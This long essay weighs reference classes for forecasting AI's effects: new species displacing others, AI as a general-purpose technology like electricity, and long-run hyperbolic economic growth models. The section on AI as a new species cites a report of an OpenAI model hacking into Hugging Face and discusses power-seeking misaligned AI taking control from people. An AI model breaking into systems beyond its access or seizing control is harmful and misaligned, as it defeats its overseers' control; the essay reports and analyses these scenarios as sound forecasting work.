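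The choice of column depends on what made humans dominant. Freitas-Groff divides by eight because there are eight living species of great ape and, as far as he knows, only humans have driven others to extinction. This makes sense for someone who doubts that greater intelligence usually brings dominance, a doubt Carlsmith raises about chimpanzees and mice. It makes much less sense for someone who already assumes that AI will surpass humans at whatever made humans dominant. That person should use the column for humans alone, but the estimate then relies on that assumption, which the extinction record can't support.

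The gorilla problem is about control, so extinction may also be the wrong thing to count. Freitas-Groff therefore estimated the share of resources a new species takes over. Humans use about half of all land but only 15% of the Earth's surface, and humans and their livestock make up 4% of animal biomass but 0.016% of all biomass. After also averaging over other primates, he gets fifty-year estimates ranging from less than one in ten billion to 50%, with an arithmetic mean of 6% and a geometric mean of 0.014%. These estimates are a weak guide to Russell's question because none of them measures control over what happens to the gorillas.

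### Ten years, fifty years or the whole period

Most of the extinctions took a long time. *Homo sapiens* had lived in Australia for about 13,500 years when the large animals disappeared, according to *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*. Even if the losses had been spread evenly, only about 0.3% of the genera would have died out in the first fifty years. On Madagascar, *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* puts hunters in the north more than 4,000 years ago but dates the collapse of large animals in the wetter regions to about 1,000 years ago. In New Zealand, the large animals may have disappeared less than 150 years after people arrived, if the latest estimates of human arrival are right.

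Freitas-Groff's estimates for the three time windows are:

| Time since the newcomer appeared | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 16.5% | 1.64% | 0.10% |
| First 50 years | 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Whole period | 67% | 8.91% | 1.19% |

The fifty-year figures are so close to those for the whole period because he measures time in computation as well as calendar years. If AI changed the world as slowly as early humans did, he would set all the estimates based on humans to zero for both ten and fifty years. But he also estimates how much computation all human brains had performed by the time the large animals died out, and how likely AI is to perform that much more within a given time. He puts that probability at about 25% for ten years and 100% for fifty. The highest ten-year estimate is 67% multiplied by that 25%.

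The choice of time window therefore affects the judgment of risk mainly through an assumption about the speed of AI. Computation is a questionable measure of that speed, because building factories or persuading governments takes time however fast an AI computes. Calendar years are also a poor measure, because early hunters spread on foot and their numbers grew over generations, whereas people can copy an AI system in minutes.

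A much longer timescale again raises doubts about the cause. ABC Color's *Desaparición de megaherbívoros africanos* (2026) reports on a study that dates the start of the decline in Africa's largest plant-eaters to 7.2 million years ago, long before humans hunted them. An analyst who starts counting 50,000 years ago could blame modern humans for the end of a much older decline.

### How much AI resembles a new species

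These numbers are useful only if AI would gain and use power in roughly the way humans did. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks it could not, because humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by being the first to gain symbolic language and a culture that accumulates knowledge, and that step from zero to one cannot be repeated. AI Impacts lists a similar objection, that humans may owe their dominance more to shared culture than to individual intelligence.

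This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but a smaller gap in capability can still be enough for one group to take control of another. European empires conquered peoples who had language and culture. AI systems can also learn from the written record of human culture, so they don't have to build a culture from nothing. However, the conquered peoples mostly survived, which suggests that a smaller gap makes loss of control more likely than extinction.

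Another difference is that people design and train AI systems and choose which ones to keep. In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick uses a passage from Russell to attack the idea that people will control AI because they made it. The gorillas' ancestors also produced the human lineage, and this did not help gorillas. But those ancestors did so by accident and could not test or correct early humans. Freitas-Groff accepts that human design could make his species figures too high, but he leans slightly toward thinking them too low because AI might improve itself.

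Ngo replies that human wishes are complicated and that the tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. Gardels gives the recent example of an OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident shows that training does not reliably prevent behavior developers don't want, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could take control from people trying to stop it.

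AI also has no evolved appetite or need for habitat. Humans wiped out other species by hunting them, spreading disease and taking their land, and Freitas-Groff concedes that the first two may be irrelevant to AI. But he argues that in all three cases, a species used its surroundings without regard for its neighbors. Energy, land and materials could be useful to an AI system with almost any large goal. Ngo is more cautious, noting that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence. A system without that drive might leave people alone, however intelligent it was. A more capable species' indifference also doesn't by itself determine whether another species survives. In Yudkowsky's example of ants, builders destroy individual heaps, but ants as a group are thriving.

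Finally, AI systems run on chips, power stations and data centers that people build and maintain. Early humans did not depend on mammoths in this way. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* suggests mutualism as a rival comparison, in which two species each provide something the other needs. AI's need for people would protect them only while it lasted, and it would end once robots could run the whole supply chain. Even before then, people might not be in charge. More than a billion cattle are alive today because people find them useful, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out. But people decide how cattle live and when they die.

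## AI as one more technology: electricity, agriculture or something larger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that extinction from AI has any reference class, but they do offer one for AI's effects on society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI like a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, because people find uses for them throughout the economy and keep improving them for decades. A "normal" technology in this sense can still have enormous effects. The argument has three premises:

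1. A technology changes society only after people have invented it, turned it into products, adopted those products and reorganized their work around them, and each stage has its own speed limit.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to get through these stages, mainly because people and organizations change slowly.
3. AI faces the same limits, and making it more capable does not remove them.

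Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's transformative effects will take decades, which leaves people time to adapt. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

Slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage and what slows it down:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
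| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms |

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that the later stages depend on the earlier ones, but the earlier ones can advance only by learning from the later ones. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to learn from driving on real roads. If this holds for AI in general, laboratories can't advance AI very far ahead of its use in the outside world.

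### Why electric factories took forty years

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from "The Dynamo and the Computer," a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David that compares computers with electric motors. According to History News Network's summary, inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

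The delay came from the design of factories. A steam-powered factory ran every machine from one engine through belts that all turned at the same speed, so owners stacked several floors around the engine. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. In 1904, eight years after a transmission line began carrying power from Niagara Falls, electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

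For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturers got less than 1% more output each year from the same labor and capital. From 1919 to 1929, the gain was more than 5% a year. A forecaster in 1919 who extended the earlier rate would have expected a rise of at most 10% over the next decade, but the actual rise was more than 60%.

Steam also took decades to raise productivity across the economy. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect its overall productivity.

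The second premise is therefore well supported. But the history of electricity is less reassuring about time to adapt. The long wait before factories were ready helped only people who could tell that a change was coming, and the gains then arrived quickly. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 branches of American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s.

### The position in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the core of their argument as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. By "transformative" they seem to mean an effect like electricity's, whereas many AI forecasters reserve "transformative AI" for AI with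 an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

Kapoor and his coauthors want to reform institutions as well as rely on them, and medicine is their main example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and his coauthors agree that trials are an obstacle but think the discussion should go on to whether regulators can make them faster.

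Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about speed doesn't depend on AI reaching a technical limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. Evidence about adoption and output can therefore at least partly settle the argument, but benchmark scores can't.

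### How large an effect forecasters expect

Even people who agree that AI is a technology can disagree about which technologies to compare it to. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for regular forecasts about AI. Its survey of April and May 2026 used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities that AI will have reached each of the top three levels by 2040. The first row of this table is what remains after subtracting them from 100%:

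| Level | Meaning | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Electricity is the most popular single comparison, but the expert forecasters thought it just as likely that AI would match agriculture or the rise of humans. Using electricity as the only reference class leaves out outcomes to which they assign about a third of the probability.

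A panelist who chose level 8 for 2040 was predicting that AI would have as large an effect as electricity, but considerably faster. The forecast date is 18 years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while electricity had hardly changed factory productivity 18 years after the light bulb of 1879. The prediction fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's importance better than their view of its speed.

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

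Individual forecasts were more stable than these averages suggest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The answers are opinions about which comparison fits, so they can't show that a comparison is right. But superforecasters started out more sceptical than experts and have closed about half of the gap, which is some evidence that their scepticism did not come only from better forecasting habits.

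### How often technologies jump

Slow adoption would give people time to prepare for AI, but they would have less of it if AI's capabilities jumped suddenly. AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in past technologies. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, calling ten years "substantial" and a hundred years "large."

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports on 21 case studies covering 38 trends. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora, so the technologies were not chosen at random. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. Of the 88 substantial jumps in total, 39 were large, but only ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, produced a large jump that the researchers considered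 robust.

The number of jumps depends heavily on what the researchers measured. Two measures of the size of the British navy's largest warships account for 17 of the 88 jumps.

Large jumps occurred in 15 of the 38 cases, or 39%, but this base rate is too high for technology in general because people had suggested the cases for their apparent jumps. AI Impacts offers it only as a loose upper bound. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* arrived at 32% from a different list. AI Impacts replied that it had investigated seven of the clearer candidates on that list and found large jumps in three. It added that the true rate was probably much lower, because some entries were as broad as "robotics" and a single jump anywhere in the category counted.

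These are also rates per technology, and a forecaster usually needs a rate per year. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 38 trends covered 200 years. A 39% chance of a large jump in 200 years is about 0.25% a year, or 2.4% a decade. Someone who followed ten independent measures of AI progress would then have about a 22% chance of seeing a large jump in at least one of them within a decade, so the same historical record gives very different answers depending on whether the question is about one particular measure or any of them.

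AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the base rate of large jumps as low, then considers whether AI might be an exception. One reason it considers is that humans are far more successful than their closest relatives, though little evolutionary time separates them. That argument returns to species, rather than technologies, as the reference class. Most of the recorded jumps also had modest consequences, since a much larger warship, for example, is not a new kind of technology. The survey supports a low starting estimate for sudden leaps in any one capability, but it provides little evidence about how fast the effects would reach society.

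### Whether AI has spread faster

Critics of the normal-technology argument often say that AI is already spreading faster than its predecessors did. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the developer of the Claude models, calls the speed of adoption unprecedented. It notes that 40% of American employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. It also says that AI seems to be following the usual pattern of adoption, only faster and more intensely.

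Esposito and Zhang compared AI with earlier technologies by counting the years from each one's first usable product. For AI they chose GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in February 2019. By the second quarter of 2026, about seven years later, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. Computers had reached 46% in 1993, sixteen years after the first mass-market personal computers. But the internet had reached 42% by 2001, six years after it opened to commerce, so AI's pace has a precedent.

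The comparison with computers changes with the starting date. Esposito and Zhang give dates for three milestones, and counting from each produces these results:

| Clock starts at | AI, years to reach 45% of workers | Computers, years to reach 46% | AI's speed relative to computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough (the AlexNet image-recognition system, 2012; the microprocessor, 1971) | 13.5 | 22 | 1.6 times |
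| The first usable product (GPT-2, 2019; early PCs, 1977) | 7 | 16 | 2.2 times |
| The mass standard (ChatGPT, 2022; the IBM PC, 1981) | 3.5 | 12 | 3.4 times |

AI leads computers in every row, but its lead more than doubles from the first row to the last. GPT-2 is a debatable choice for the middle row because very few people could have used it for work.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such surveys measure the wrong thing. They call making a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people "deployment" and reserve "diffusion" for how much people use it and for what. In their 2025 guide, they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In his slides, Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but also an estimate that it accounts for only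 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming that workers get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use it, he calculates that this use raises labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Those figures are from 2025 or earlier, and use has grown since. Esposito and Zhang report that the share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau they use AI in any function rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. The objection still has force. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

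### AI that does the work of adoption

AI systems might be able to help reorganize workplaces around their own use, which electric motors could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the view that advanced systems could adapt themselves to an organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. If so, past delays would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, because much of the delay came from a shortage of people who knew how to reorganize work around the new machines.

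The review contrasts this with the view that regulatory approval, legal liability, management and infrastructure will slow AI down no matter how capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, even though people are capable of designing a better system.

Each view is probably right about some of the obstacles. AI could plausibly write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and rewrite the procedures, but it cannot grant itself a license or make a hospital accept liability for its mistakes. Adoption should therefore speed up most in lightly regulated work that people do on computers. This includes AI research, which matters for the argument about self-improvement.

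### What the output figures show

The economic effect of AI so far is small. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which does not add to American output.

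Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI construction from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms took.

Furman's estimate covers spending on building AI and the spending that rising share prices encourage. It leaves out any productivity gained by using AI, so it does not measure how useful AI is. Furman believes those gains have begun but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large." Carollo and colleagues also find small effects on productivity so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

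In July, Furman also made a forecast, which 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Furman expects labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5%, in 28 years at 2.5% and in about 7 years at 10%. Furman's forecast would be a major change by the standards of recent decades, but the much longer record of economic growth shows that an explosion of growth would look quite different.

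Small effects today are consistent with both the normal-technology argument and its rivals. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a 50% gain in AI efficiency would cut paid working hours by 4.6% if it arrived all at once, a drop that American payroll data up to early 2026 rule out. If the gain were spread over seven years, hours would dip by only 0.23%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect in the data. Electricity's effect on factories was similarly hard to see in 1900. Weak output figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but only weak evidence against the claim that it will do so in the 2030s.

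### A technology that improves itself

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that AI can contribute to its own development. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still had to come up with the ideas. Carollo and colleagues report that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research directly. Their examples include the use of AI coding tools in AI research and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If AI systems took over most AI research, progress could speed up further progress in a way that no earlier technology's did.

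Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside its technical design. But they conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. By November 2026, measuring progress toward self-improvement came first on their research agenda with Bommasani. In their early tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. The researchers see a widening gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, where it has improved rapidly.

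This evidence supports their position for now, but it is much less durable than the evidence about factories and laws because it concerns a capability that could change within a few model generations. Their argument would still hold if AI research were partly automated, provided the results still had to pass through slow institutions before affecting anyone.

A catastrophe might not have to pass through those institutions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. Even so, a technology can cause a catastrophe before it changes the economy much. Physicists achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States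 destroyed Hiroshima less than three years later, long before nuclear power stations supplied much electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, and that someone could accept one without the other. Their safety argument is mainly that keeping AI under control is not especially hard, even if people haven't given it the right goals. The slow spread of electricity does not support that claim, because electric motors do not pursue goals of their own.

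## Economic growth over ten thousand years and over the last 150

Electricity and computers both spread without much changing the long-run pace of growth in the richest countries. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a 2020 paper for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman puts the growth of American output per person at about 1.7% a year since 1820. His figures for France also average 1.7% a year from 1870 to 2019, though with larger swings.

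A forecaster who looks only at this period would expect even a major new technology only to sustain growth at roughly its usual rate. Population growth is slowing, and poorer countries can't catch up forever, so on this evidence Roodman thinks it reasonable to expect world growth of 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, world output would be about six times as large in 2100 as in 2026.

The longer record points the other way. These growth rates follow from Roodman's estimates of total world output, adjusted for inflation:

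| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |

The growth rate rose about a thousandfold between the first row and the peak after the Second World War. A forecast of unchanged growth, made at the start of one of these periods, would usually have been too low. But growth in the last row is lower than in the row before it, and a forecaster has to decide whether the acceleration has paused or ended.

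The 150-year record measures output per person in leading countries, while the ten-thousand-year record measures total world output, which also rises when there are more people. For most of history, nearly all growth in total output came from population growth, because living standards stayed close to subsistence.

### The curve that reaches infinity

A short equation describes growth that depends on the size of the economy:

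g = s·y^B

Here *g* is the growth rate, *y* is output, *s* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises with output and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

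That date takes only a few lines to work out. Output increases each year by its growth rate times its size, or s·y^(1+B). Now consider the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows and would hit zero if output became infinite. By the chain rule, it changes at a rate of −B·y^(−B−1) × s·y^(1+B), which simplifies to −B·s. Since that is a constant, y^(−B) falls in a straight line. If output today is y₀ and growth today is g₀, it reaches zero after this many years:

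y₀^(−B) / (B·s) = 1 / (B·s·y₀^B) = 1 / (B·g₀)

With growth of 3% today, the formula gives:

| B | Growth after 10 years | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 30 | 33 |
| 0.55 | 3.6% | 55 | 61 |
| 0 | 3.0% | Never | Never |

No real economy can become infinitely large, and Vinding, in *The future of growth*, points out that even present growth rates would eventually reach physical limits. The date is mainly useful for showing how soon the curve predicts extremely fast growth. The table also shows why a few years of data aren't enough to settle the argument. After ten years, growth with *B* at 0.55 is only 0.6 percentage points higher than with *B* at zero, a difference no bigger than many ordinary ups and downs in the world economy.

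The date at which an extrapolated growth curve reaches infinity depends heavily on the period used to fit it. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a curve fitted to growth from about 1 to 500 CE reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, one fitted to growth from 500 to 1000 reaches it in about 2100, and one fitted to growth from 1300 to 1950 reaches it in the late twentieth century.

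### Kremer's theory of people and ideas

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. By that date, population growth was far below its 1968 peak of 2.1%.

Von Foerster's group had no economic theory to explain the curve. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that inventing it takes no more work if a million people use it than if ten do. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows to the most that the available technology can support. If land accounts for a third of the value of output,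 a 1% improvement in technology lets the population grow by about 3%.

Together these assumptions form a loop in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and the growth rate of population is proportional to that of technology. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, so *B* equals 1.

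Kremer tested this against estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. When he estimated the exponent instead of assuming it, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the end date and the weight he gave each period.

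He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, had faster technological change. There are only a handful of such societies in history, but this evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve.

The simple version of the theory has since failed badly. For the 2019 world population of about 7.6 billion, Kremer's line implies population growth of 4% a year, but the actual rate was about 1%. Kremer expected this kind of failure. In a fuller version of his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise above subsistence, and richer parents have fewer children.

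### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson bases his reference class of growth jumps on a different reading of the same history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) treats the past two million years as three periods of steady growth. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once it fully takes over. This model missed the data by 1.7% on average. The best hyperbolic curve missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004, but it had fewer parameters to adjust.

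Hanson then asked what would happen if the economy changed modes again. The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew 144 times as fast as the farming economy. A similar jump would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The timing is much less certain. If each mode lasts for as much total growth as an earlier one did, two of his three estimates for the next jump are 1976 and 1996, which have already passed. A different way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

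The estimate of a few weeks also depends on how he joins the modes. Another version, which adds four exponentials, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

Hanson's preferred version, which predicts output doubling in weeks, has a weaker forecasting record than the one with four exponentials. He refitted both to data that stopped in 1900. The four-exponential version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. Fitted to the full data, the preferred version has industry overtaking farming in 2020 and implies world growth of roughly 5.5% at that point. Roodman's figures show 2.9% for 2019.

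### Roodman's random version

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, asked whether the farming and industrial revolutions were real breaks or just large random variations around a smooth acceleration. He added a random shock at every instant to the hyperbolic equation, using mathematics that financial economists had developed to price options, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. He then simulated twenty histories that begin with the world economy of 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have still not done so by 5000 CE.

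His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019 output, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the model is correct, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. The chance that the model is wrong is vastly larger, so this figure is useless as a real-world probability.

Roodman also varied the data:

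| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| The preferred data, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |

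Starting the record nearly a million years earlier makes little difference, and *B* stays well above zero in every row. The choice of measure matters much more, since using population instead of output delays the predicted date by more than a century. The end of the record also matters. With data up to 2000, the forecast put infinity 31 years away. Nineteen years later it was still 28 years away, so the predicted date had moved 16 years later.

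The reason is that the fitted curve implies much faster growth than the recent rate. Without the random shocks, a curve with *B* at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. A forecaster who keeps Roodman's *B* but starts from actual growth of 3% gets the 61 years in the earlier table, so the curve reaches infinity in the 2080s.

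Roodman looked for other failures by fitting the model only to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the start of the Industrial Revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly and at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

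He still thinks acceleration has a better theoretical basis than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input grows by four units, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input raises output ninefold, to 36. Output grows faster each generation because everyone can use a new idea at once.

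Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy invests in it. Robert Solow developed the best known of these models in the 1950s to explain several decades of fairly steady growth. Roodman argues that the assumption builds steady growth into the model, so the model isn't evidence that growth will stay steady.

### How much the early figures can show

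Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) objects that much of the long record is close to guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that he believed economists had not analyzed before, and found it slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single jump explains this at least as well as a long, smooth acceleration.

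An error in one population estimate can erase the evidence of earlier acceleration. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth averaged 0.037% before the year 1 and 0.061% afterward. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, growth instead fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. An error of that size is quite possible, since one database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for that year.

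Roodman tested his results against errors in the early data. When he lowered or raised the ancient figures by as much as the database suggested, the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But he moved all the early figures in the same direction, and errors in different directions could change the pattern more. Kremer partly answered a related worry, that the people who compiled the estimates might have had his theory in mind. He thought their writing suggested that they expected population to jump after major inventions and then level off, which would make smooth acceleration harder to find.

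The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, agreed that the estimates for the year 1 to 1500 might be too poor to use. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth in the first millennium was unusually slow. He added that a model with separate jumps should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters, and that the model fits the more reliable data since 1500 very badly.

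Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when the important question is whether *B* is above zero, because any positive value eventually produces an explosion. The mathematical point is fair, but the early data are also too poor to show that *B* was above zero before 1500.

His other, stronger reply is that growth that comes in jumps can jump again. Roodman notes that a series of Hanson's revolutions, each faster than the last, would lead to much the same outcome as a hyperbolic curve. Holden Karnofsky, in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, similarly thinks that if industry was a new mode of growth, it is natural to ask whether there could be another, faster one. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 Open Philanthropy report by Tom Davidson, makes the still more modest argument that even someone who trusts none of the models knows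 that growth has increased enormously, and should give some probability to its doing so again.

The estimated chance of another major acceleration in growth by 2100 depends on whether one counts years or doublings of output. Suppose there have been two such accelerations since 10,000 BCE, farming and industry. That is one every 6,000 years, which gives about a 1% chance of another by 2100. But world output has doubled only about 15 times in that time, and at 3% growth it would double three more times by 2100. Two accelerations in 15 doublings imply a chance of roughly one in three. Counting doublings makes more sense if economic activity itself produces the inventions that speed up growth, as both Kremer and Roodman assume. Two events are far too few to give a precise rate by either method.

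### The break around 1960

Around 1960, the world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking. Scott Alexander's essay *1960*, which draws on conversations with Christiano, attributes this to the end of the link between output and population. For thousands of years, more output had meant more food, more people and more inventors. Then parents in richer countries began having fewer children than they could afford to raise. The extra output went into higher living standards and into machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but "can't invent things."

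This explanation accounts for both the acceleration and its end with the same mechanism, but the timing fits less neatly. Alexander himself dates the end of hyperbolic growth in Britain to somewhere between 1850 and 1900, while American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Kremer's statistical tests showed little sign of a break around 1970 when he gave more weight to long periods, but they did show one around 1960 when he weighted all periods equally. He still thought the slowdown was different in kind from earlier ones, because it was caused by rising income rather than war or disease.

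One might have expected growth per person to slow sharply once the supply of new inventors stopped accelerating. Alexander suggests that it held up partly because a growing share of people became researchers, even as new ideas became harder to find. If so, growth since 1870 may have been steady because opposing trends happened to cancel out for a while. A forecaster would then have less reason to treat 2% as a rich country's natural growth rate, and growth could slow next as easily as it could speed up.

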